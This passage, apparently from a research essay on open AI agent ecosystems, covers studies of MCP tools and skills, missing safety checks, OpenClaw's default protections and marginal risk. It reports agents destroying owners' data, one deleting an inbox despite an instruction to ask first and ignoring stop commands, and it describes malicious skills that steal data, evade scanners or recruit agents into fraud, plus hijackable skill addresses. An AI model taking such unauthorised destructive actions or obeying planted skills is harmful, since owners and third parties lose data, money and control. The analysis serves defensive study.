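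This is a good answer where maintainers accept the extra work and the complaints from users whose skills stop working. It also requires action from a few maintainers rather than thousands of users, and the maintainers are easier to persuade or pay. But users can turn off defaults in open software, as Long did with his permission prompts.

Buterin's writing suggests another answer, that some protections work well even when many people ignore them. In the 2025 essay, he imagined a pandemic in 2042. Air filters had already slowed the virus, and it died out with only 60% of people following the basic advice on masks and staying at home.

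Something similar could happen with a harmful skill that spreads from agent to agent. Suppose each infected agent passes the skill to two others. One infection leads to two new ones, then four, and 1,024 in the tenth round. If 60% of agents have a scanner that always blocks the skill, each infected agent infects only 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak ends after about five infections in total. But if the scanner catches the skill only half the time, each infected agent still infects 1.4 others on average, and the outbreak keeps growing.

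This makes careless users less of a problem than they were in the shared workspace, where a single unprotected agent let the intruder in. But it doesn't help with harms that don't spread. If the woman's agent sends Daniel her medical records by mistake, it doesn't matter how many other people have installed the message check.

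## What open agent communities have built so far

The explanations so far rest mostly on surveys and on older software such as Apache and Debian. Public catalogues now list huge numbers of agent tools, which allows a more direct test of these explanations. The first large counts come from two studies with data up to February 2026, one of tools on MCP servers and the other of skills. Later counts are much bigger, and one casts doubt on the best-known result.

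### 177,436 tools on MCP servers

Stein searched for MCP servers on GitHub and in a registry called Smithery. The GitHub search covered projects with at least one star that mentioned "mcp server" in their name, description, tags or README. Stein started with 73,338 candidates, removed duplicates and projects without stars, and used an AI model to filter out documentation and unrelated code. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. In January 2025 there were only about 4,900 public tools.

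The model then sorted the tools by the kind of work they support, using 12 broad categories based on the US Department of Labor's list of job tasks. Researchers at Anthropic had already sorted conversations with its Claude chatbot the same way, so the results can be compared.

| Kind of work | Share of tools | Share of server downloads | Share of Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and other IT | 67% | 90% | 52% |
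| Business, finance and customer service | 18% | 5% | 11% |
| Science and technical analysis | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| Art and culture | 3% | Under 1% | 15% |
| Education, staffing and training | 1% | Under 1% | 8% |
| Everything else | 5% | 1% | 6% |

Software's lead is consistent with programmers building tools for other programmers. The rows for art and education are too, since people used a chatbot for that work far more often than developers built tools for it. But part of this gap probably exists because a chatbot can write a poem or explain fractions without any tools.

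The classification is only moderately reliable. Stein asked 14 people with degrees in machine learning to classify samples without seeing the model's answers. They chose the same kind of work as the model for 74% of tools and 78% of servers. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.57 for tools and 0.32 for servers, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The download figures have a different weakness. They cover only the 3,854 servers that Stein could match to the main download sites for JavaScript and Python software, and they count downloads rather than use. A programmer who sets up a coding agent on a new virtual machine every morning may add a download each time, even if the agent never calls the tool, while a bookkeeper who switches on a ready-made calendar connector in Claude adds none. The figures therefore overrepresent programmers. As a check, Stein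 looked at Smithery's usage records, which include servers that run on somebody else's computer. Software's share there was about 80%, or 75% in a more detailed table in the same study.

Public counts can't include unpublished tools, such as the many that companies write for internal use and those that some individuals keep to themselves. This matters for the dispute over motives because unpublished tools are the clearest cases of people building for their own use. Counting only public tools makes that motive look less common than it is.

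### From reading to acting

Stein also classified the tools by what they do. Action tools, which change something outside the agent, made up 27% of downloads in November 2024, when Anthropic released the protocol, and 65% by February 2026. Human labellers agreed with the model's classification on 81% of tools, with a chance-corrected score of 0.7, so this classification is more trustworthy than the one by kind of work.

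The change came more from what people downloaded than from what developers published. Servers that give an agent general access to a web browser or a whole computer, for example, stayed at about a fifth of published servers, but their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%. Of those downloads, 94% were of servers that could act. Among the companies' own servers, action tools' share of downloads rose even faster, from 21% to 71%.

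To get the 65% figure, however, Stein counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. Suppose, for illustration, that a browser server has 18 tools for clicking and typing and two for reading pages. Each download then adds 18 to the action total and two to the reading total, even if the agent mostly reads. The rise is probably real, since people did turn to servers that can act, but the figure is a poor guide to how often agents act.

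### What companies' servers do to the volunteer picture

Stein used two popular lists to estimate how much of the catalogue of 19,388 servers came from companies. The lists mark servers published by registered businesses, such as PayPal, Stripe and Google. These official servers held 8,469 of the tools, a little under 5%, but received 45 million of the 78 million downloads, or 58%.

Downloads were also concentrated on very few servers. On the JavaScript site, 13 servers received 79% of them, and on the Python site the top 13 received 43%. One of the official servers, Playwright, lets an agent control a web browser. It is free and open source, but it is a Microsoft project rather than a hobby project.

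Individuals publish most of the variety in agent tools, but companies' tools account for most downloads. Following a few dozen popular servers would therefore reveal more about what agents can do in practice than reading ten thousand obscure ones.

Research on open models suggested that company strategy would matter more for harnesses and standards than for the small tools around them. That seems true of the number of tools, but not of their downloads.

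The 58% could be too high or too low. A start-up missing from the lists counts as unofficial, so the companies' true share may be larger. But automated systems may install a popular server again for every job, which would inflate its total. Stein acknowledged that the results are sensitive to mistakes about a few heavily downloaded servers.

### 40,285 skills

Ling and colleagues had an AI model sort the listings on skills.sh into 20 categories and found that 54.7% were for software engineering, even though people who can't program can also write skills. The largest category, with 24% of all listings, was infrastructure, which covers work such as setting up servers and cloud accounts.

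Web search skills made up only 1.4% of listings (567), but they averaged 1,268 installs each. The next highest averages were 266 for audio and video skills and 235 for code-writing skills. Multiplying each category's size by its average installs gives web search about 12% of all installs, roughly eight times its share of listings.

A single skill with 500,000 installs would raise that average by nearly 900, so the typical search skill may be no more popular than any other. Some kinds of search skill also had few installs. Those for looking things up in academic papers and other specialised sources averaged 73, and those for live data such as share prices averaged 48.

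Ling and colleagues also looked for repetition and found that 46.3% of listings shared a name with at least one other, ignoring capital letters and special characters. A few names appeared more than 100 times, which they took as a sign that people were reposting skills or publishing them automatically from templates. Names are a crude test of repetition, since two skills called "code review" may contain different advice, and two skills for rescheduling meetings may have unrelated names.

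Finally, they had the model read each skill and judge the worst that could happen if somebody misused it or the agent made a mistake.

| Risk level | What the skill could do at worst | Example | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read public information | Looking up the weather | 54% |
| 1 | Read private information | Reading emails | 5% |
| 2 | Make limited changes that are usually reversible | Adding a calendar event | 30% |
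| 3 | Move money, destroy data, change passwords or run any command | Deleting part of a database | 9% |

The skill that moves Thursday's meeting would be at level 2. A skill can be at a high level without being malicious. One that manages a company's passwords is at level 3 because of the damage somebody could do by hijacking it. Of the software engineering skills, 14% were at level 3, the highest rate of any group, and they made up around four fifths of all level 3 skills. Programmers prefer to build tools for their own work, and in doing so they have also built most of the powerful ones, largely because programming involves running commands and handling secret keys.

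### Later and larger counts

The catalogues have grown greatly since February. According to *Skill-Composer* (2026), by November 2026 the SkillsMP marketplace indexed more than 4 million skill files and ClawHub had more than 85,000 skills. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports 24,135 servers in the official MCP registry on 22 August, up from 16,548 less than six weeks earlier.

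These totals include many servers and skills that nobody can use. Afsar picked 400 servers at random from those that users install on their own computers through the JavaScript site, and tried to start each one once. Of these, 195 worked, 150 failed to start and 53 needed a password or key. For *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected skills from three marketplaces and GitHub in the spring, and found that 21,800 of the skills in the marketplaces' indexes were no longer at the listed location. After removing identical copies, they had 238,180 skills.

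Download counts are also becoming a worse measure of use, because they miss servers that run only remotely, which users connect to over the internet without downloading anything. The share of such servers rose from 43% to 50% between Afsar's two dates.

*Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) extracted 1,328,233 tools from the source code of servers on 17 marketplaces. Only 15% of the tools it classified were for software development, compared with Stein's 67%.

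Stein and Tang and colleagues classified and sampled servers differently, so their figures don't show that communities turned away from programming between the two studies. Stein's IT category covers designing, running and maintaining any IT system. Tang and colleagues split such work between several of their 18 categories, so a tool that queries a company's database would be IT for Stein but might be data for them. Software development and infrastructure alone make up 26% of their total, and their categories for data, security, the web and AI would add more. Tang and colleagues also included servers with no stars, which Stein left out.

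So the user-innovation prediction that tools for people who can't program arrive later remains untested. A real fall from 67% to 15% would have strongly supported it. Testing it would require applying the same categories to servers from both dates.

Skills, at least on ClawHub, seem to fit the picture of volunteer development better than MCP servers do, because their downloads are less concentrated. *After the Party* (2026) covers 65,175 skills listed in June, with 62 million downloads in total. The top 1% of skills received 21% of downloads, compared with 79% for the top 1% of MCP servers on the JavaScript site. The median skill had 515 downloads, which is suspiciously high for an obscure page of instructions, and some of those downloads may come from programs that copy the whole catalogue.

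### Which explanations fit

The table compares the main findings with what each explanation would lead one to expect.

| Finding | Own need | Enjoyment and learning | Signalling | Company strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of skills are for software engineering | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Web search skills are few but heavily installed | Fits if one good skill serves everybody | Fits if upkeep is dull | Fits poorly | Depends on who published them |
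| Thousands of capabilities have a single tool | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits for specialised services |
| Many tools do the same job | Fits if writing one is quicker than finding one | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits poorly |
| Company servers get most MCP downloads | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Fits |

The best-known finding is that agent skills for programming are abundant. It is also the least useful for choosing between explanations, because several fit it. Programmers need these skills, enjoy writing them and hope other programmers will admire them, and companies want programmers as customers.

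*Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 11,497 programming skills by stage of work. About 25% were for writing code, 21% for testing it and 19% for reviewing it, while 5% were for deploying software and 2% for working out what it should do. Many programmers find testing and review tedious. Those who have to do these chores have a good reason to write skills for them, because they can describe the work once and the agent does it from then on. The large shares for testing and review therefore don't rule out enjoyment as a motive.

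Cao and colleagues offered a different explanation. Testing and review follow standard procedures and give clear results, so they are easy to turn into instructions. Working out what software should do depends on knowing the particular project and the people who want it. That knowledge is another example of von Hippel's sticky information, and the difficulty of sharing it would limit what people publish whatever their motives.

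The same study found that security auditing was the third most common activity, with 1,970 skills. These are skills for software work, so most of them presumably help an agent look for flaws in the user's own program rather than check the agent itself.

Web search is a better test of signalling. The average web search skill had 11 times as many installs as the average infrastructure skill, yet there were 17 infrastructure skills for every web search skill. If people built skills to get noticed, more of them should have chosen web search, the category with the most installs per skill. This is evidence against signalling, but not strong evidence, because a few skills probably account for most of the web search installs, and a newcomer couldn't expect to match them.

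Search skills may be scarce because web search is a best-shot good, meaning that one working skill can serve everybody. Infrastructure skills are harder to share because each team sets up its servers differently, so a skill that suits one team may be useless to another. Ling and colleagues added that search skills take a lot of work to maintain, since the services behind them change their interfaces and limits. Both explanations could be true, and under either one, the small number of search skills doesn't show that users lack web search or that companies have avoided publishing them. Firms that sell search services have an obvious reason to publish these skills, but the study doesn't break installs down by publisher.

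Rare tools are also evidence against the idea that developers build tools to signal their skills to employers. Tang and colleagues divided the tools they classified into 58,915 narrow capabilities and found exactly one tool for nearly a quarter of them, such as managing a pronunciation dictionary. The median project behind these tools had two stars, which is unlikely to impress an employer, so the developers probably built them because they wanted to use them. However, in a check of 200 tools, 13% were in the wrong category, so some of these rare tools may have equivalents that the researchers missed.

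Von Hippel's finding that most users have only one major innovation to share may not apply to agent communities. Holzbauer and colleagues traced about 126,000 skills connected with skills.sh to 7,950 owners, an average of 16 each. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) used a sample that excluded both the most popular skills and the unused ones, and had 6,309 listings from 2,392 publishers, an average of fewer than three each. A skill is a much smaller thing than a new scientific instrument, and a few people who publish whole collections can raise the average a lot. Still, the comparison suggests that agent communities depend less than the ones von Hippel studied on people who contribute once and leave.

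Duplicate tools are the finding hardest to reconcile with the idea that people build what they need. If people built only tools they needed and couldn't already get, there would be far fewer duplicates. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools, all on different servers, that send email through Gmail. One of the projects had 1,015 stars and others had none. Of all the tools, 98.5% had at least one alternative and 74% had at least 20.

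The idea still holds if writing a tool takes less time than finding somebody else's and deciding whether to trust it, which is plausible for agent tools. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (2026) reported that many MCP projects are lightweight wrappers around other software. AI help, which Stein detected in more than a quarter of servers, makes them even quicker to write. Suppose that a Gmail tool takes an hour to write with an AI coding agent, while comparing the eighteen existing ones and reading their code for anything suspicious takes two. It would then be sensible to write another.

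Learning explains duplicate tools as well as need does, since a Gmail tool is a good first project whose result is easy to check. Signalling explains them less well, since few employers will be impressed by another version of a common tool. The counts can't distinguish need from learning, because either could produce the same tool. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask developers whether they still use what they published.

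Some duplicates may be copies. Afsar compared the descriptions of 2,766 tools on the servers that started and found no close matches between different authors, which suggests that people write their own tools. But earlier research found copied code throughout MCP projects, so some authors may copy the code and reword the description.

The duplicates are a mildly hopeful sign for safety tooling. The developers of 18 servers each found time to write the same email tool, so if nobody has written a good check on what such a tool sends, a shortage of programmers' time is unlikely to be the whole reason.

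## What they leave undone: checks, permissions, review and upkeep

Many skill authors leave out instructions that would each take about a minute to write. For example, a skill for moving meetings could end with an instruction to reopen the calendar and confirm that the meeting is on the right day. Another line could explain what to do if the calendar rejects the change.

In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined 84,200 skills from 7,776 GitHub projects. They found that 92.5% of the skills described what they could do, but only 35.2% included steps for verifying a result, and 49.6% explained how to recover from a failure. An AI model did most of the sorting, and its labels matched human labels for 88% of the passages the researchers checked. The sample covers only skills with more than three recorded changes, so it misses those that people published and then abandoned,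 which may well contain fewer checks.

Huang and colleagues suggested that skill authors concentrate on the task and rely on the agent, or on a person watching it, to deal with failures. Von Hippel's idea of sticky information, meaning knowledge that is hard to pass on, may explain why this seems safe to the author. A bookkeeper who writes a skill for sorting invoices knows roughly what the total should be, so she will notice if the agent skips a page. A stranger who installs her skill may miss the error because he doesn't know what total to expect.

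Haste probably explains some of the omissions too. Of the same skills, 28.9% didn't say when an agent should use them, which makes an agent less likely to pick them. These authors left out information that would help get their own skills used, so they weren't neglecting safety in particular.

### What authors change after publishing

Huang and colleagues also studied why people change skills, using 5,628 of the more active ones. About half of the changes (50.4%) improved a skill that already worked. Of all changes, 16% filled in missing detail, 10% improved the background knowledge in a skill, and 9% made a skill easier for agents to find.

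Verification steps accounted for 4.7% of the changes and recovery steps for 7.1%, compared with 18.6% for the main procedure. Much of this gap exists because nearly every skill has a procedure to edit, while only about a third have verification steps.

Security was a fairly rare motive for changing a skill. The AI model labelled 1,156 changes as security improvements, and the researchers kept 876 after checking them by hand. They then ran two scanners on each skill before and after the change and compared the number of high or critical warnings.

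| Scanner | Fewer warnings | Same number | More warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 133 (15%) | 633 (72%) | 110 (13%) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 95 (11%) | 717 (82%) | 64 (7%) |

The large middle column looks worse than it is, because a change couldn't reduce serious warnings in a skill that had none. A scanner that searches for stolen passwords may also not detect a change such as adding "ask before sending the message".

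The increases are more surprising, because on Cisco's scanner they nearly cancel out the reductions. Some may be false alarms, since a skill that warns against dangerous commands has to name them. Others may be real mistakes. Either way, an author can't tell from these scanners whether a security change worked. Huang and colleagues proposed running the same tasks before and after each change and comparing what the agent does.

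Most skills received little upkeep. In the full sample, 58.5% had fewer than five changes after they were created, and only 4% had more than 20. Of the frequently changed skills, 87% came with extra documents, scripts or files tied to a particular project. This fits the view that people maintain what they need, because a change to the project can break the skill for everyone working on it.

When authors did return to a skill, 83% of changes came within a week of the previous one. This figure counts only gaps that ended in another change, so abandoned skills don't lower it. The data also end in April 2026, about six months after Anthropic introduced skills, which is too early to show how many skills will be actively maintained in two years.

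Abandoned skills can become dangerous. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills in two registries that pointed to seven GitHub projects whose old addresses were open to takeover. When someone renames a GitHub account, another person can sometimes register the old name, put new instructions at the old address, and reach everyone who later installs the skill. One of these skills had 2,032 downloads. The researchers registered the names to keep attackers out. ClawHub largely avoids the problem by storing its own copies of skills, so its users depend less on authors keeping control of their old account names.

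### What programmers tell their coding agents

Many software projects contain a context file, a page of standing instructions that a coding agent reads before it starts work. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 projects and labelled a sample of 332 by hand. Of the sample, 75.9% covered testing, 70.8% gave details of how to write the code, and 68.1% described the structure of the software, but only 14.8% mentioned security. Given the sample size, the true share for security is probably between 11% and 19%.

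Developers mentioned performance just as rarely, in 14.5% of files. They seem to leave out most qualities an agent can finish the job without, including security. Some may also have left out security because a separate program checks every change for flaws.

The high figure for testing contrasts with the 35.2% of skills that include verification. The two studies used different categories, and software is unusually easy to test because a project often has tests that the agent can run with one command. But incentives also differ, since people who write a context file have to work with the code the agent produces, while someone who publishes a skill never sees most of the results.

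Developers also keep these files, which they rely on in their own work, up to date. For each of the three coding agents in the study, between 59% and 67% of the files had changed more than once. In a sample of 100 later changes, 92 altered the instructions themselves and only eight were pure tidying.

### A registry that doubled in three months

According to *After the Party*, ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills on 20 March 2026 to 65,175 on 22 June, a net gain of about 350 a day. At five minutes per skill, reviewing a day's additions would take 29 hours, or roughly four people working full time, seven days a week. Volunteers would struggle to keep up, but a foundation with paid staff could do it. By mid-July the rate had fallen to about 130 a day.

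Most skills showed no visible sign of review. In June, 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had a comment. These figures don't measure how many people had read a skill, because most readers leave no trace. A star may also mean only that somebody liked the idea.

Sometime after March, ClawHub's pages also stopped showing comments, so people who find a problem with a skill have one fewer place to warn others.

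*After the Party* also reports that 85.06% of the skills with readable text showed signs of privileged access, such as running commands (58%) or using the internet (57%). The signs were mostly matches for certain words and patterns. A web address counted as a sign of internet access, so a harmless skill that linked to its own help page could be included. Signs of destructive actions, such as deleting data, appeared in only 1.6%. The 85% figure is therefore a poor measure of danger, but it suggests that few skills consist purely of advice.

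Nearly every skill had at least one automated scan result, but the three scanners often disagreed. Of the 61,990 skills that all three covered, 23,702 were flagged by at least one scanner and passed by another. To see which was right, two reviewers decided whether each of 180 skills needed a closer look by a person, without seeing the scanners' results.

| Scanner | Share of skills needing a closer look that it caught | Share of its alarms that the reviewers agreed with |
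|---|---|---|
| One based on a language model | 61.06% | 67.40% |
| VirusTotal, which combines other companies' scanners | 25.11% | 50.74% |
| One that looks for fixed patterns | 21.67% | 74.84% |

The reviewers wanted a closer look at about 24% of even those skills that all three scanners passed, so a clean result offers only limited reassurance. These rates come from 276 skills that the researchers could match exactly to archived copies, and may be quite different for the whole registry. The reviewers flagged privacy and financial concerns as well as malice, which is a broad standard for a scanner to meet.

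An earlier survey, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has a similar problem of definition. It scanned 31,132 skills from December 2025 and reported at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. A vulnerability could be deliberate malice, careless code, or something merely risky, such as access to far more files than the skill needs. Only 5.2% of skills had patterns that strongly suggested malice.

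Skills for security testing had the highest rate, at 67.4%, because a skill that simulates a break-in looks much like one that commits it. Liu and colleagues also found that skills that included scripts had about twice the odds of a vulnerability. Their survey is more useful for deciding which skills to review first than for estimating how many are harmful.

### The protections in OpenClaw, and which ones are on

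OpenClaw has many protections, but the owner has to turn on some of the most important ones. According to its May 2026 security documentation, an agent could by default run commands on its owner's computer without asking first. OpenClaw described this as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX means user experience). The design assumes one owner who trusts the agent and wants it to work without stopping to ask.

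The documentation also included stricter settings that owners could copy, which block all commands, and described a built-in audit that checks for common mistakes and can fix a few of them. OpenClaw advised owners to start with the least access that works and add more as they gain confidence, but its default for commands starts with broad access.

When OpenClaw announced version 2.0 at the end of August, it focused on ease of use and mentioned security only in a list of areas the release had changed. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 Makes Setup Easier, but Upgrades Still Need Care* (2026), a summary of a user's review, lists new protections including a store for a team's passwords and keys, explicit controls on installing plugins, and a closer link between an approval and the action it covers.

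OpenClaw 2.0 added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, and its password store didn't encrypt passwords on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register, a technology news site.

The documentation OpenClaw published after the release covers sandboxing, read-only access and what to do after a suspected break-in. It extends the assumption of a single trusted owner to teams whose members trust each other, and warns that people who don't trust each other should run separate copies.

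| Protection | Default | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting connections only from the owner's own computer | On | The owner |
| Asking before the agent runs a command | Off | The owner, and anyone the command affects |
| Running untrusted code in a sandbox | Off | The owner |
| Hiding quoted messages from people the owner hasn't approved | Off | The owner, since such messages can contain instructions that trick the agent |
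| Auditing the settings for common mistakes | Runs when the owner asks | The owner |

ClawBeat's *I Gave OpenClaw Access to My Mac* (2026) describes a user who tested a September version and still saw the setting "Default (Full Access)". In a second test, described in ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026), the agent read, changed and deleted files outside its assigned folder. OpenClaw's own audit had flagged the missing sandbox as a critical problem in that setup, which combined a small model with web access, but the owner could see the warning only after running the audit.

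Leaving approvals off can be a reasonable choice for the owner. Suppose her agent runs 50 commands a day and each approval takes her five seconds (the numbers here are invented). Approving them all would take about 25 hours a year. If approvals prevent an accident that has a 5% chance of happening each year and would take up 100 hours of her time, they save her an average of five hours a year, so she turns them off. But if the accident would also take up 1,000 hours of other people's time, approvals save everyone combined an average of 55 hours a year, more than twice the time they take.

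A sandbox takes less of the owner's attention, but it can stop useful things from working. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has the same problem as the volunteer projects. Its users must also turn the sandbox on themselves, and Claude Code Docs' *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* includes advice on fixing what it breaks. The sandbox covers only the commands the agent runs, not its file tools or any MCP servers. The important difference from the volunteer projects is that Claude Code normally asks for permission as well, even for commands inside the sandbox, unless the user chooses otherwise.

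### Evidence that the gap is smaller

Many skills that scanners flag no longer look suspicious when checked alongside the project they came from. A skill that reads passwords looks alarming by itself but is normal in a password manager's GitHub project. Holzbauer and colleagues tested this on 2,887 skill-project pairs, using skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own AI-based check had flagged. After an AI model read part of each project, only 15 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two researchers also inspected 18 of the flagged projects and judged all of them harmless.

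This is strong evidence against a large share of skills being malicious, at least outside ClawHub. The test excluded ClawHub's skills because they had no GitHub project to read. An attacker could still build an innocent-looking project around a harmful skill. The test also provides little evidence about missing checks, because an honest skill that never verifies its results would pass. Checking the original sample of 3,000 cost only about $24, though, which is encouraging for registries.

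Another reason for doubt is that safeguards can exist outside the skill. If the harness requires approval before every message, messaging skills don't need to mention it, and one check in the harness is more dependable than thousands of instructions that a model might overlook. A good model may also reread the calendar after moving a meeting without being told to. The 35.2% figure therefore understates how often agents check their work, though nobody can tell by how much from the skills alone.

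Companies have also put safeguards around OpenClaw. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes NemoClaw, which limits the files an agent can reach and asks the owner before the agent contacts a website that isn't on an approved list. OpenAI runs similar persistent agents inside a sandbox, with automatic review and monitoring. But home users have to find and install something like NemoClaw themselves, and few have engineers to help them as OpenAI does.

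OpenClaw's contributors also repair security flaws, although open-source programmers reported in 2020 spending only about 2% of their time on security. The release notes for an early 2026 version, copied in NewReleases' *github openclaw/openclaw v2026.2.1*, include at least seven security fixes. One made the agent ignore strangers on the streaming site Twitch, and another stopped commands from running through a back door. Four of the seven entries include thanks to a named contributor, which gives some public credit for repair work that is otherwise hard to see.

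### Protection for owners and for everyone else

User-innovation research predicts that people will protect themselves before strangers, and OpenClaw's protections mostly fit that prediction. Its security overview lists 18 pages, and none of their descriptions mentions the people an agent writes to. The access controls restrict who may message the agent, but Daniel needs a limit on what the agent may send him. The full backups that OpenClaw added in October also protect the owner's data.

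NemoClaw has the same emphasis. It lets an agent contact GitHub and Telegram without asking, so its list of approved sites wouldn't by itself stop an agent from pestering a maintainer like Scott Shambaugh or sending someone unwanted messages.

Authors are also careful when a mistake would cost them money. Holzbauer and colleagues searched 238,180 skills for passwords and keys left in by accident, and found only 12 that still worked. Some authors may have leaked keys and cancelled them before the researchers looked. A stranger who finds a working key can run up a bill in the author's name, so authors have a good reason to remove or cancel it. They have less reason to add a recovery step for somebody else's agent.

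The prediction is less accurate about timing. If owners valued their own safety highly, we would expect the sandbox and approvals to be on, but they are off. The likely reason is that even after a volunteer or a company has written the sandbox, each owner still has to put up with interruptions and broken skills, and many would rather take the risk. User-innovation research is mostly about whether people will build a tool, so it is less useful for predicting whether they will leave it switched on.

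Protections for owners get built first, but this doesn't show whether members' needs or companies' interests decide what gets built, since companies whose customers run agents would also protect owners first. A protection for people like Daniel would be better evidence, because neither the owner nor the company's sales department has much reason to ask for it.

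## Whether these capabilities add to risk

OpenClaw's permissive default settings sound dangerous, but they don't show that open agents have made people less safe overall. Someone who loses her files to OpenClaw might otherwise have lost them to a company's closed agent or a badly written script.

### Counting only the added risk

Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds, compared with what would have happened without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) used this idea to judge how much open models help people who want to do harm. The idea works equally well for agents, and for both accidents and misuse.

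Suppose 10,000 people run an open agent and 2% of them have a serious accident in a year, for a total of 200 accidents (the numbers are invented). Without open agents, 6,000 of these people would use a closed product with a 1% accident rate and the other 4,000 would have no agent, so there would be 60 accidents. Open agents therefore add 140. Of these, 60 happen because the open agent is riskier than the closed one, and 80 because it attracts people who wouldn't otherwise have an agent. If safer default settings cut the open agent's accident rate to 1%, it would add only 40.

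Kapoor and colleagues divided the assessment into six steps, which the table applies to a skill that steals passwords.

| Step | Question | For a password-stealing skill |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do the harm, and how? | A thief publishes the skill on a registry |
| Existing risk | How much of this harm happens already? | Thieves already hide such programs in other free software |
| Existing defences | What already protects people? | Virus scanners, and logins that need a second code |
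| Added risk | What does the open technology change? | The skill can use accounts the agent is logged into |
| New defences | How easily could people respond? | Registries can scan skills, and owners can use a sandbox |
| Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | That scanners improve as fast as thieves do |

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six may still be right about the dangers, but on their own they don't show that open models added to the dangers.

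They also worked through two cases. They found that open models had added considerably to the problem of fake sexual images of real people, because the models made such images easy for non-experts to produce and defences were weak. They judged the added risk from automated searches for security flaws to be low, because attackers had long had free tools for this and defenders could use the new ones too. But they made that judgement in February 2024, on the assumption that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. Models have become far better at finding flaws since then, so somebody needs to repeat the assessment.

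The test doesn't account for benefits, so a tool that adds some risk may still be worth publishing. It also can't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### Releases that nobody can take back

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that small risks from open models can pass the test one at a time and still add up to a large one. If 20 new tools each raise the risk by 5% over the previous level, the total risk ends up about 2.7 times as high. A reviewer who compares each tool only with those already public might approve all 20.

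Bengio and colleagues also stressed that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Hosting sites can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but determined people can find or keep copies. People can also alter an open model to remove its safety training. When somebody does harm with an altered model, it is unclear who should be held responsible.

Agent software is just as hard to recall. ClawHub can delete a harmful skill from its catalogue, but the copies on people's computers remain. However, many open agents run on closed models, whose providers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Nobody can do this when an open harness runs an open model on its owner's computer, so openness could add the most risk in that case.

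### An accident with an inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs work on AI alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. She told it to ask before acting, but it started deleting her messages. She described "watching it speedrun deleting your inbox" (Fortune, 2026). It did not stop when she told it to, and she had to shut it down from the computer it was running on.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, in which a harness shortens a long conversation to fit what the model can read at once. A limit built into the harness wouldn't have depended on the model's memory.

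The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but the database records only that it tried to delete them.

Similar accidents happen with closed products. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes another accident with Claude, in which the professor also lost a year of lecture notes.

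These cases show that closed agents can also destroy their owners' work, but not whether open agents do so more often. OpenClaw's looser defaults are a reason to expect that they do, but news reports can't confirm it, because they don't include how many people used an agent without trouble. They also favour striking stories, such as an alignment director losing control of her own agent.

### Attacks through shared skills

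In early February 2026, Koi Security documented 341 malicious skills on ClawHub. Another security company, Bitdefender, reported that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the first few weeks were malicious. ClawHub responded by adding automatic scans.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the registry from February to May and found five malicious skills that ClawHub still hadn't blocked. Two stole information from Mac computers, one evaded the scanners, and two misused agents to make money for their authors. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them. In June ClawHub announced that Nvidia would also help screen skills.

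The fall from 341 skills to five doesn't measure how well the scans worked, because different researchers found the two sets by different methods, and Unit 42 may have missed some. Unit 42 also sells protection against such skills, so it has an interest in publicising them, but OpenClaw deleted all five, which supports Unit 42's findings.

Criminals hid harmful code in free software long before agents existed. Unit 42 argued that skills make this worse because a malicious skill acts with the agent's access. If a user installs a skill to reschedule meetings and has let her agent use her calendar and send messages, a malicious skill could do both without breaking into anything.

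This extra risk comes mostly from letting strangers publish skills, and a closed agent that installs skills from strangers has the same problem. It is therefore more useful to compare registries than to compare open and closed agents. A company that read every skill before listing it would presumably let fewer harmful ones through, but it would also offer far fewer. Most skills on ClawHub show no sign of human review.

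### Deliberate misuse

Somebody also used one of the five skills to harm other people through agents. The skill recruited agents to pool cryptocurrency for a new token's launch, on terms that let the organiser profit at the expense of later buyers. Unit 42 called this financial fraud but gave no figure for victims or losses.

Frauds of this kind are much older than AI, but agents may make them easier to run because the organiser no longer has to persuade each participant. An owner who installs the skill without reading it may not know that her agent has joined a fraud, and the later buyers may never have used an agent.

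Serious misuse doesn't require a specialised tool. Stein cites a 2025 cyber espionage case in which attackers exploited general-purpose tools for running code. Programmers use such tools every day, so a registry that banned everything designed for crime would still have listed them.

### Payment tools

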